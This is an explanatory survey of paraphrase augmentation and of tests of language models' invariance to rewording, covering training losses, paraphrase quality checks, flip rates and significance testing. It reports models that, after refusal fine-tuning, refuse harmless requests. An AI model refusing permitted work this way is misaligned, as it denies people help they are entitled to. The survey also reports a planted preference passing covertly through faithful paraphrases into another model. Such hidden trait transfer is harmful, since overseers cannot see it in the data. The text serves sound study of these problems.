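# Paraphrase augmentation: do language models learn content or surface form?

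## Background: rewording examples to train a language model

Paraphrase augmentation means adding reworded copies of existing examples to a language model's training data while leaving the target answer or behaviour unchanged. Developers hope that the model will then learn the examples' content (whatever stays the same across all correct rewordings) rather than their surface form (the particular words, order and format of each example). The method takes little human work because another language model can write the copies, and developers apply it to anything from a few dozen robot commands to web text on the scale of a trillion words.

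*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) discusses a request that a developer might pair with a refusal: "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?", in which actors will pose as genuine customers. A model could learn at least five things from this one example. It could learn the exact string and refuse only when that string appears again. It could link refusal to a few trigger words, such as "create a video", and refuse to help a parent film a school play. It could learn the sentence pattern, a polite question followed by a statement of purpose. It could learn the kind of request and refuse to fake endorsements however a user asks for them. Or it could learn the reason, that the video would deceive buyers, and also refuse to help forge a safety certificate. All five fit the example equally well because they produce the same refusal.

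Models do learn some of the unwanted lessons. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training request, so that a request about stealing documents from a filing cabinet became one about retrieving them lawfully. A version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless versions before fine-tuning and all of them after fine-tuning on refusals alone. This is weak evidence, because a model that had learned to refuse everything would give the same result. A second run gives stronger evidence, because ordinary requests with helpful answers carried most of the training weight. The model still refused 71% of the harmless versions, 71% of light rewordings of them, and 45% of versions that dropped several of the original objects and actions. It had learned more than the exact wording of the training requests, but not the reason for refusing them, since none of the test requests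 was harmful.

Sentence patterns can play the same role. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts, with each type of fact always written in one fixed sequence of parts of speech. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, then gave the expected answer 93% of the time, whether synonyms or antonyms replaced the key words. The paper also gives the example of a nonsense question with a familiar pattern, "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which still drew the answer "France". The fine-tuned models gave the expected answer to such nonsense much less often (13% of the time for the largest), so the pattern did not replace meaning completely.

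The last two of the five lessons are harder to tell apart. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a data set with this kind of ambiguity. Their model acts as a dispatcher of trading ships, and in all 8,192 fine-tuning examples the most profitable choice is also the one that a charter of rules prescribes. Before fine-tuning, one copy of the model had trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. In test cases where the charter and profit favoured different choices, the charter-trained copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit-trained copy chose profit 92% of the time. Both copies had the same fine-tuning examples, so those examples cannot have determined which motive each copy acted on.

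### How a model trains on an example

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text from an enormous and varied collection. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but does not yet behave like an assistant. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set. Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with desired responses, which the model learns to predict. In reinforcement learning, the model instead generates its own responses, which are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores reflect human preferences or, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes for mathematics and code, correctness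 that a program can verify.

The stages of training differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a fully open model. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage then used 100 billion tokens of text selected for code, mathematics and general knowledge, and the next stage used long documents. Supervised fine-tuning, tuning on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning came last. Reworded copies can be added at any of these stages.

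For supervised fine-tuning on $n$ pairs of a prompt $x_i$ and a response $y_i$, the ordinary loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The augmented loss puts $M$ wordings of the prompt in place of one and averages over them:

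$$L_{\text{aug}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i^{(m)}\big)$$

Suppose that a model gives the right refusal a probability of 0.9 after the original wording and 0.1 after a paraphrase. The ordinary loss on the original is about 0.11, which leaves little to correct. The augmented loss over both wordings is about 1.20, nearly all of it from the paraphrase, and training now pushes there. (Where the training text is a plain document with no prompt, the rewording alters the predicted tokens themselves, and the average runs over $M$ versions of the document.)

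At each step, developers usually draw one version at random instead of computing the whole average. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, show that this suffices because, over many draws, the updates point the same way as updates on the full average. They also prove that averaging over transformed copies reduces the variance of what a model learns from limited data, provided that the copies follow the same distribution as the originals. If the distributions match only approximately, the copies introduce a bias, and augmentation can do harm. Their theorems concern transformations that can be undone exactly, such as rotating an image. Rewording has no exact inverse, so the theorems can guide expectations for text but don't guarantee the same results.

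For the testimonial request, the augmented loss penalises a model that has learned only the exact string. It also penalises reliance on trigger words or on one sentence pattern, if enough of the copies drop those words and break that pattern. If twenty copies all began "Can you help me", the loss would not penalise reliance on that opening. The loss also does not distinguish between a model that has learned to refuse this kind of request and one that has learned the reason for refusing it, because every correct rewording is still a request for a fake testimonial. Reworded refusals do not discourage a model from refusing too much either. For that, developers add a second term to the loss, over harmless requests with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues use their stripped requests for this term.

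### Making and checking paraphrases

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as units of language with the same meaning, regardless of their words and structure. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" are paraphrases even though they share no words. Removing "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses its meaning, even though every other word stays the same. Word overlap therefore does not reliably show whether two sentences mean the same thing, which makes paraphrases easy to produce but hard to check.

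The older method is back-translation, in which a system translates a sentence into another language and then back again. The newer one is to ask a language model for a rewording. Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025), in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, compared the two methods on Reddit comments labelled by emotion. For each original and its rewording, they measured the share of distinct words that appeared in only one of the two sentences. They also measured cosine similarity, which compares numerical vectors that a separate model computes to represent each sentence's meaning (1 is a perfect match). Back-translation with DeepL scored 0.50 on the first measure and 0.87 on the second. GPT-4, asked for one paraphrase at a time, scored 0.82 and 0.70. Its paraphrases thus changed more of the words but scored lower on similarity of meaning, though that score may have been lower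 partly because the words changed. Back-translation with GPT-4-turbo scored 0.96 and 0.15, which suggests that the output often had little to do with the input.

Prompts can control how a text is changed. *KItCAT* (2026), a paper on injecting knowledge into models, uses prompts to change verb tenses, simplify vocabulary, or reverse the order of sentences, with the requirement that every fact stay intact. Other prompts change the genre. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) distinguishes rewriting web pages as clean, encyclopedia-like prose from rewriting them as questions and answers. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) add tables, tutorials and mathematical word problems. An auxiliary view is a text that presents the same knowledge in another genre or from another angle. It changes more than the wording, and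 it may also omit material or, as with a newly written word problem, add some.

Developers most often check rewordings by setting a threshold on a similarity score. *RePro* (2025) builds this check into training by rewarding the rewriting model for staying above a threshold on BERTScore (a word-by-word comparison of meaning vectors), keeping the structure and not growing too long. A second language model can also judge the rewordings, or developers can test them on a task. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) reports that reworded instructions led to about the same task score as the originals, roughly 0.2 on a measure of text overlap.

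None of these is safe on its own, and combining two may not be enough. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) kept a reworded robot instruction only if a language model judged it equivalent to the original and their cosine similarity passed a threshold. One author then checked 240 of the surviving paraphrases and found that 78 (32%) changed the task. This was one person's judgment, but even half that rate would put many wrong examples into a training set. A paraphrase can also fail by barely changing the original. In *VWEN* (2026), which covers a small Vietnamese paraphrasing model, the base model did well at light rewording largely because it returned near-copies.

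A faithful paraphrase can also pass on a preference of the model that wrote it. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. They kept only the paraphrases that a judge scored above 0.95 out of 1 for fidelity, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. That copy named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a neutral version of the model. The increase was 11 points for eagles and 2 to 3 points for two other animals, while owls showed no significant effect. The same model wrote the paraphrases and was trained on them throughout, so the finding may not extend to paraphrases from a different model.

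### Where developers use it

Rewording also broadens small data sets that would otherwise be too narrow. The prompt-translation work above had 539 training examples and gave each instruction ten paraphrases. Robot control is an extreme case. Li and colleagues point out that the standard models for LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, are trained and tested on the same ten instruction strings. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) uses 20 paraphrases for each of 40 such instructions and replaces the original with one of them with probability 0.8, so the original wording appears 20% of the time and each paraphrase 4%. In *CoBoVLA*, Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write 27,222 paraphrases for 231 instructions, about 118 each, and removed the 74 that exactly matched a test paraphrase.

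At the largest scale, developers rephrase web text for pretraining. Niklaus and colleagues cite two trillion rephrased tokens for one data set, Nemotron-CC, and released 486 billion of their own as FinePhrase. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes rephrasing as one part of a system that prepared seven trillion tokens for a commercial model. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports rewriting 84 billion tokens of text of low educational value as textbooks, children's textbooks or blogs for a German model meant to run on phones. The rewritten text came to 73 billion tokens, probably because the rewriting dropped repetitive and colloquial passages.

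Rewording here is mostly meant to produce better text, and only incidentally to make the model give the same answer to every wording. Plain restatement does not seem to be the useful part. Niklaus and colleagues trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on half original and half rephrased text. Encyclopedia-style paraphrases gave an average benchmark score of 13.1, below the 13.8 from a good unrephrased web collection, while mathematical word problems gave 15.3. They also found that rephrased text needs to be mixed with original text. Tutorials alone scored 12.3, and tutorials with web text scored 14.3. Rewriting models also introduce repetitive surface patterns of their own. Of 10,000 outputs from one such model, 7,619 began with the same word.

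### A ladder of variation

The cases a model handles after training can differ from its training examples in more than wording. The table shows five kinds of difference applied to the testimonial request, ordered roughly from closest to the original to furthest.

| Rung | What changes | The request at this rung |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Words and sentence structure | "I need a hand filming a bogus customer review, with hired performers as the buyers." |
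| Format | The form in which the request arrives | A filled-in order form. Product: testimonial video. Cast: actors. Role: satisfied customers. |
| Problem details | Names, numbers, objects | "Write forty five-star reviews of my mattress from people who never bought it." |
| Situation | The model's role and what is at stake | The model manages a shop's website and finds that the reviews due for publication are by staff. Nobody has asked about them. |
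| Domain | The field of activity | A laboratory wants plausible readings to fill the gaps in a safety test. |

A model that had learned only the exact string would fail on the first rung. One that relied on trigger words or a sentence pattern might handle some rewordings but fail on the order form. A model that had learned to recognize the kind of request should succeed up through the mattress reviews. For the website and the laboratory, it needs to have learned something like the reason for refusing. Refusal isn't an option on the website, so the model has to work out what the reason implies there.

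The ladder applies to facts and problems as well as to values, although changing an example can also change its answer. If three boxes of twelve pens become five boxes, the method stays the same but the answer changes from 36 to 60, so a developer has to work out a new answer. Paraphrase augmentation keeps the target fixed by definition, so it directly varies only the first rung. Any effect on the other rungs has to come from how the model generalises, and the question is how far up the ladder that effect reaches.

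## What counts as invariance to wording

The test for the lowest rung of the ladder is to reword a prompt and see whether the model's answer changes. This test needs an exact definition because answers also change by chance, and a model can keep its answer for a bad reason, such as giving the same answer to everything.

Let $z$ be the content of a prompt and $c$ one way of expressing it. A function $g$ combines the two into the prompt itself, $s = g(z, c)$. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, give a simple case. "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" have the same $z$ and a different $c$. A model is invariant to wording if, for every content $z$, every answer $y$ and every pair of wordings $c$ and $c'$,

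$$p_\theta(y \mid g(z,c)) = p_\theta(y \mid g(z,c'))$$

The definition compares answer probabilities rather than single answers. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 to one wording and 0.6 to another, it is not invariant, but a test that records only the most likely answer will show no change. A model that answers "yes" half the time to every wording is perfectly invariant, although about half its answers will differ between any two runs.

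Requiring free-text replies to match word for word would be too strict, since two replies can give the same advice in different sentences. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, compare what they call task-relevant behaviour: a reply's conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. Their prompts vary a person's race or gender rather than the wording, but the same definition works for paraphrases. They point out that no general procedure extracts this behaviour from open-ended text. In practice, a second model has to score or compare the replies, and its errors affect the measurement.

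The function $g$ also depends on an unstated assumption. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) likewise treats a text as a combination of content and style, and a proof in the paper requires that each text has only one content and one style, and that the two vary independently. Ordinary language often breaks both conditions. "We met at the club", an example from Wahle, could refer to a nightclub or a sports club. And a doctor is more likely than a patient to write "pneumothorax", so the choice of word carries information about who is asking. Someone therefore has to decide what belongs to $z$ before the definition is exact.

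### Accuracy, repeated runs and worst cases

A model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording is invariant, so *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) treats invariance as independent of correctness. The two tend to go together, though. When *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reordered the options of multiple-choice questions, the more accurate models changed their answers less often (a rank correlation of −0.95). But training can improve one without the other. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a light form of fine-tuning reduced the answers that changed after rewording from 23 to 7 out of 158. Correct answers went from 133 to 130, a difference well within chance.

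Invariance to wording is also different from consistency across repeated runs. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, put 50 clinical dilemmas to 12 models ten times each. The typical model made the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. Repeating a case does not show whether the recommendation would change if a doctor described it differently. Sadanandan and Behzadan make this point about CheXOne, an X-ray model whose developers report high "self-consistency" over repeated samples. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's tests, 10% to 15% of rewordings changed the model's answer, depending on the data set.

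Worst-case accuracy is the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording tried. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports it alongside accuracy on the original wording, average accuracy over all wordings, and best-case accuracy, the share of questions that the model gets right in at least one wording. Across 13 models, original and average accuracy were close, worst-case accuracy was lower, and best-case accuracy was higher. Worst-case accuracy mixes correctness with invariance, since a model that is always wrong is invariant but scores zero. It can fall but not rise as testers add paraphrases, so scores from studies with different numbers of wordings are not comparable.

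### Separating rewording from chance

The numbers in this example are invented. A model answers 100 questions, once in the original wording and once reworded.

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the original wording | 68 | 12 |
| Wrong in the original wording | 10 | 10 |

Accuracy falls by only 2 points, from 80% to 78%, because the 10 gains nearly cancel the 12 losses. The flip rate, the share of questions on which the answer changes, is at least 22%. It could be higher because the model may have given two different wrong answers to some of the 10 questions it got wrong both times.

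Could the fall in accuracy be chance? McNemar's test, which Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use to compare two versions of a model on the same questions, considers only the items that changed. With $b$ losses and $d$ gains, the statistic is

$$\frac{(b-d)^2}{b+d} = \frac{(12-10)^2}{22} \approx 0.18$$

A value above 3.84 would be significant at the usual 5% level. An exact version of the test treats the 22 changes as fair coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 10 comes up 83% of the time. So these data give no reason to think that rewording lowered accuracy. A lopsided split can be significant with far fewer changes. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) uses an example with 8 gains and 1 loss, and a split at least that uneven comes up only 4% of the time.

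McNemar's test compares the number of losses with the number of gains, so it does not measure invariance. With 11 of each, the statistic would be zero even though the flip rate was 22%. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* applied the test to batches of slightly reworded questions and found no significant differences. This is good evidence against a large one-way shift in accuracy, but the result would have been the same if rewording had turned right answers wrong as often as it turned wrong answers right.

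To interpret a flip rate, researchers need to know how often answers change when the prompt does not. They can measure this retest baseline by running the identical prompt again. It isn't zero even when a model always picks its most likely next token. Kübler and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model twice on about 25,000 questions with the same command, and 1.3% of the scores changed. On different hardware, 2.7% changed. These changes come from rounding, because computers add long lists of numbers with limited precision and the order of addition slightly alters the total.

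Suppose the retest baseline in the invented example is 6%. Rewording then accounts for roughly 22 − 6 = 16 percentage points. The subtraction is approximate because a chance change can undo one caused by rewording. If the two kinds of change were independent, the true figure would be about 18 points.

The paired test can also compare the flip rate on a retest with the flip rate after rewording. Suppose 4 items changed both times, 18 changed only after rewording, and 2 changed only on the retest. A split as uneven as 18 to 2 comes up by chance about 4 times in 10,000, so this model is sensitive to wording. Kübler and colleagues object to using flips as evidence that a model has got worse, because harmless changes also cause flips and there is no principled way to say how many to expect. For rewording, a retest under the same conditions gives the expected number.

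The baseline also has to match the way a study counts flips. *PSF-Med* counts a question as flipped if any paraphrase changes the answer. If each of five paraphrases has an independent 6% chance of getting a different answer, a model with no sensitivity to wording would appear to flip on 27% of questions.

Real models show the same cancellation as the invented one. Faghih and colleagues compared each model's answer to the original question with its most common answer over all wordings. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen 3 1.7B was equally accurate by both measures, but the two differed on 23% of questions. Some of these changes were to or from "not attempted", which the study also counted as an answer. On SimpleQA, the same model was right about 1% of the time and the two measures still differed on 22% of questions, so nearly all of those changes must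 have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

Sampling many answers to each question gives a fuller picture than comparing two. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed thousands of meaningless made-up words before each question and estimated the probability of a correct answer from 20 samples with the added text and 20 without. They estimated the noise floor by comparing two groups of samples that both lacked the added text. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy did not change, but its probability of answering a given question correctly shifted by 4.3 points on average, with the noise floor subtracted. For the newer GPT-5.5, the average shift was 2.4 points. The method would work equally well for paraphrases, though this study added nonsense instead of rewording the questions.

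### Over-invariance

A model that gives the same answer to every prompt has a flip rate of zero, so it satisfies the definition of invariance even though it has learned nothing about any question. A robot-control model might also become invariant by ignoring its instructions.

Sadanandan and Behzadan looked for something similar by replacing each X-ray with a plain grey image. Of three models, MedGemma-27B had the lowest flip rate under rewording (9.4%), but 85% of its answers stayed the same without the X-ray. The smaller MedGemma-4B flipped more often (18.2%) and kept 66% of its answers. This shows that a model can have a low flip rate while making little use of the image. It is not strong evidence of a general trade-off, because the third model flipped most often and still kept 71% of its answers, and on a broader set of questions MedGemma-27B flipped more often than MedGemma-4B.

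Over-invariance means giving the same answer when an edit has changed the meaning. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call an input "fickle" if an edit that preserves its meaning changes the model's output, and "obstinate" if an edit that changes its meaning does not. They trained BERT, an early language model, on sentences with synonyms swapped in. The success rate of attacks with synonyms fell from 36% to 11%, but the model also learned to overlook some changes in meaning, and the success rate of attacks with antonyms rose from 56% to 63%. When they also trained the model to separate sentences from their antonym versions, the rates were about 26% and 34%, both lower than with ordinary training.

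*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, August 2025) tested for over-invariance in moral ratings. The researchers edited 30 short scenarios from earlier psychology research, keeping most of the words but changing the meaning. In one, a person who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did so "to shave him". The 374 human participants rated either the original or the edited scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both versions ten times.

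The average human rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48. GPT-4o-mini's rating hardly moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. In a scenario about a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners, another edit changed "wrongfully" to "rightfully". Human ratings dropped from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.86 to 3.81. Over all 30 scenarios, the average change was 2.20 points for people, 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B, and 1.25 for CENTAUR, a version of Llama fine-tuned on human answers from psychology experiments.

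The instructions, which were the same for people and models, warned that surprising words were not errors, which makes it less likely that the models took "shave" for a typing error. A better objection is that the human average is not a correct answer. Some edited scenarios were bizarre (one featured an "elderly mosquito"), and people disagreed widely about many of them. The result is also weaker for Llama and CENTAUR. The correlation between their ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly from the human one after correction for multiple comparisons, although a separate regression analysis found that they responded differently from people. All four models are now old. Still, their ratings had matched human ratings almost perfectly on the original scenarios, so agreement on familiar wording did not guarantee that a model would respond to a change of meaning.

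Somewhat stronger models have shown the same weakness in programming. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, changed single words in 50 coding problems, such as "max" to "min", and ran the resulting programs on the original tests. A program that still passed had solved the original problem instead of the edited one. Only 54% failed, and some of those failures were probably ordinary mistakes, since the models also failed about 8% to 15% of the unedited problems. But the function name in the prompt still described the original task, so the prompt contradicted itself. With a neutral name, about 66% failed.

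### When do two wordings share content?

Both kinds of error depend on a judgment about meaning. Liu and Soh (2022), in *Towards Better Characterization of Paraphrases*, require each sentence to entail the other, but even this strict rule leaves room for dispute over pairs such as "Wonderworks Ltd. constructed the new bridge" and "Wonderworks Ltd. is the constructor of the new bridge". An earlier survey had classed them as different in meaning because the second does not state that the bridge is finished. Liu and Soh count them as paraphrases because most readers would take them in the same way. The widely used Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus is much looser than either position. Liu and Soh found that 77% of 3,900 paraphrase pairs in it disagreed on at least one name, quantity or similar detail, such as how much a stock's price rose.

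Whether two wordings are interchangeable sometimes depends on the task. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick", another of Wahle's examples, are interchangeable if the question is whether to call a vet, but not if it is about breeds. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a test question that asked for "two terms" used to describe weather. A paraphrase replaced the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" with a description of how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows. Both annotators objected that the question had asked for terms.

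Changes in tone are harder to classify. In *Framing Matters* (2026), retelling a decision in value-laden language changed models' choices about 21 percentage points more often than a plain paraphrase did, while more vivid narration changed them no more often than a paraphrase. The effect of value-laden language is a large failure of invariance if the content stayed the same, but some of the changes may be reasonable if the language also shows what the narrator cares about.

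Politeness should not change the answer to a factual question, but a warmer reply to a warmer request seems harmless. Demir and colleagues would still count it as a difference, because their definition requires tone to match. Switching from third to first person can add information. "I took money from my sister" describes the same act as "A man took money from his sister", but it also identifies the person asking as the one who did it, which matters for advice, though perhaps not for a point of law. A moral verdict that changes with the point of view is therefore not automatically an error. Casual wording can also imply a context. Someone who asks about "lumps in the lungs" instead of "pulmonary nodules" may need a simpler explanation, though the yes-or-no answer should stay the same.

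Testers can settle these cases for a particular task before they see any answers, though no general rule covers them all. Demir and colleagues did this for about 2,500 pairs of prompts, labelling each by whether the demographic difference should affect the response. Testers can also check how much the disputed cases affect the results. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) found that only 10 of one medical model's 114 flips came from rewrites that had changed the clinical question or reversed its polarity. Faghih and colleagues had people check about 1,250 of their pairs, and between 92% and 98% passed, depending on the data set. In the invented example, an 8% error rate could explain at most 8 of the 22 changes, while the 32% error rate that Li and colleagues found in reworded robot instructions could explain all of them.

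### A two-sided test

A model must pass two tests before we can say it has learned content. First, rewording a question should change the model's answers no more often than asking the same question again does. Second, when an edit changes the right answer, the model should give the new right answer. A different answer isn't enough, because a model that answered at random would also change its answers often. A model that always gives the same answer passes the first test but fails the second, while a model that has memorised exact strings fails the first.

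*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) included both edits that preserve meaning and edits that change it, but noted that the second kind is hard to generate automatically because each edit needs a new correct answer. This may be one reason tests of rewording alone are so common. The two results should be reported separately, since an average could hide a weak score on one of them. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for models that match captions to images. One score measures how much paraphrasing a caption changes its match with the image, and another measures how often a caption with a wrong object, colour or number scores below the true one. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to a model's internal representations, which should be close together for paraphrases and further apart for different meanings.

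For the testimonial request, the first test is whether the model still refuses when a user asks for the fake video in different words. The second is whether it helps when the request is changed to use real customers instead of actors. The models that Xue and colleagues fine-tuned on refusals did badly on the second kind of test.

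## How much rewording a question changes a model's answer

Most tests of invariance to wording use factual questions and mathematical problems, because each has a known answer that a correct paraphrase leaves unchanged. Rewording usually moves a model's overall score by a few points but changes a larger share of its individual answers, some for the worse and some for the better. Researchers sometimes take a fall in the score as a sign that the model had memorised the original questions, though faulty paraphrases and unfamiliar words can also lower the score.

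### How researchers build a rewording test

Faghih and colleagues used a method similar to that of most such studies. They took questions from four public benchmarks: SimpleQA (obscure facts), TruthfulQA, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). They then had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase the questions. To vary the paraphrases, they included a random hint in each request, such as to reorder the clauses, switch between active and passive voice, or adopt a casual tone.

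The first filter removed any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the two questions asked for exactly the same thing, and a smaller model checked that each question entailed the other. On GSM8K, about eight paraphrases per problem passed all three filters.

The filters must not depend on how the tested models answer, since discarding the paraphrases that a model got wrong would hide the effect of rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which tests decisions rather than knowledge, filtered its 285 rewritten prompts with two independent judge models. Each judge compared every prompt with its original, and the study removed any prompt that either judge flagged. The remaining 262 prompts produced no reliable shift in the decisions of four models.

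Faghih and colleagues next ran every wording with random sampling switched off. Four of the 13 tested models also graded the factual answers, and a grade counted only if at least three of the four agreed. The researchers then compared the answer to each original question with the answers to its paraphrases.

### Small shifts in score, many changed answers

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues published ParaRel, an early test of this kind. They asked for the same fact in several sentence patterns, and the models of the time often gave inconsistent answers. In 2023 and 2024, researchers turned to the prompt around the question. Sclar and colleagues changed only details such as separators, capitals and spacing, and accuracy varied by as much as 76 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews this period, also cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.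 These figures are extremes from older models, and recent tests of typical paraphrases have found much smaller shifts.

Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, tested two 7-billion-parameter models on about 300 questions from each of the easy and hard parts of ARC, a multiple-choice science test. Each model answered questions that the other had reworded, with the answer options unchanged. Rewording lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy from 90% to 84% on the easy questions and from 89% to 83% on the hard ones. Mistral's accuracy fell from 84% to 74% on the easy questions and from 75% to 69% on the hard ones.

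These drops are probably not due to chance. A six-point drop is a net loss of about 18 questions out of 300, which would be significant under McNemar's test unless more than 84 answers had changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. The quality of the paraphrases is a bigger worry. They were checked automatically for length and for whether they differed from the original, but not for meaning, and Navarro Carranza found when checking by hand that some paraphrases had added or dropped information.

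Faghih and colleagues used stricter filters and more models and found a more mixed pattern. The counts below, calculated from their percentages for GPT-4.1, compare the result for the original wording with the most common result across all wordings. "Not right" includes questions the model declined to answer.

| Benchmark | Questions | Right, then not right | Not right, then right | Change in accuracy (points) |
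|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 1,040 | 45 | 46 | +0.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 405 | 18 | 13 | −1.2 |
| GSM8K | 970 | 17 | 13 | −0.4 |
| MATH-500 | 143 | 6 | 1 | −3.5 |

On SimpleQA, the gains and losses in correct answers cancel almost exactly. About 54 other responses switched between a wrong answer and no answer, which doesn't affect accuracy.

Medical questions show the same contrast. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on multiple-choice questions about microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing the questions did not measurably change any model's accuracy, but it changed between 8% and 23% of the answers. The paper does not report how often answers change when the same wording is repeated, so some of these changes may be chance.

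SlideChat, a model built for pathology, was the most consistent of the four, but it still changed a quarter of its answers when only the sentence introducing the question was different. Its consistency is weak evidence that it reads slides reliably, because in another part of the study it scored 74.8% with the slide and 74.4% without it. Most of its advantage over the general language model inside it seems to come from patterns in its training questions.

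### Average and worst-case wordings

The results so far mostly show the effect of a typical paraphrase. Worst-case accuracy, which counts a problem as solved only if the model answers every wording correctly, can be much lower. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of GSM8K problems in the original wording and 89.7% on average across all wordings, but only 70.0% in every wording.

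Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report an even wider gap in *The Wording Effect*. They tested eight open-weight models on an average of 20 versions of each problem. GPT-OSS-20B scored 94.8% on the original GSM8K problems. It scored 99.0% when it had to answer at least one version of each problem correctly, but 38.0% when it had to answer every version correctly.

Many of these versions went well beyond paraphrase. Some set the problem in the world of a chef or a detective, and others recast it as a computer program. Breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions turned 49% of the models' right answers wrong, while adding blank space turned 12% wrong. In one example, the original problem is to find the total thickness of the books on a shelf, given the thickness of each. The paper prints a shortened form of the version split into smaller questions, and it has no measurements. The model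 Phi-4 replied that it had too little information, which was correct if the full version also lacked the measurements.

Worst-case scores magnify such faults, because one bad paraphrase is enough to make a model fail a question. People who checked the GSM8K paraphrases of Faghih and colleagues rejected 7.6% of the pairs. If these faults occurred independently, nearly half the problems would have at least one faulty paraphrase among eight. This may help explain why GPT-4.1's worst-case score was lower on GSM8K (70%) than on the harder MATH-500 (85%), where people rejected 5.4% of the pairs.

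Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with GPT-5 as a second judge of the paraphrases. The gap between best-case and worst-case accuracy remained large. But the share of problems on which a model's result on the original wording differed from its most common result fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, while staying near 13% for GPT-3.5. Doubtful paraphrases therefore probably caused a third to a half of the mismatches for the two GPT-4.1 models, but few of those for GPT-3.5.

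Best-case scores, by contrast, can overstate what a model knows on multiple-choice tests. A model that guessed at random among four options each time would get a question right in at least one of 20 wordings 99.7% of the time. The best-case scores of 90% to 97% that Thakur and colleagues found on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, are therefore poor evidence of hidden knowledge.

A tester can also search for paraphrases that cause wrong answers. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write them. The model earned a reward only if a judge found that the paraphrase kept the question's meaning. In the last stage of training, the paraphrase also had to lead another model to a wrong answer. They then tested models on questions that each had first answered correctly. On SimpleQuestions, a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-3B failed 40% of its questions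 when given one paraphrase of each, and 87% when given five and a wrong answer to any of them counted as a failure. GPT-5 failed 10% and 26%.

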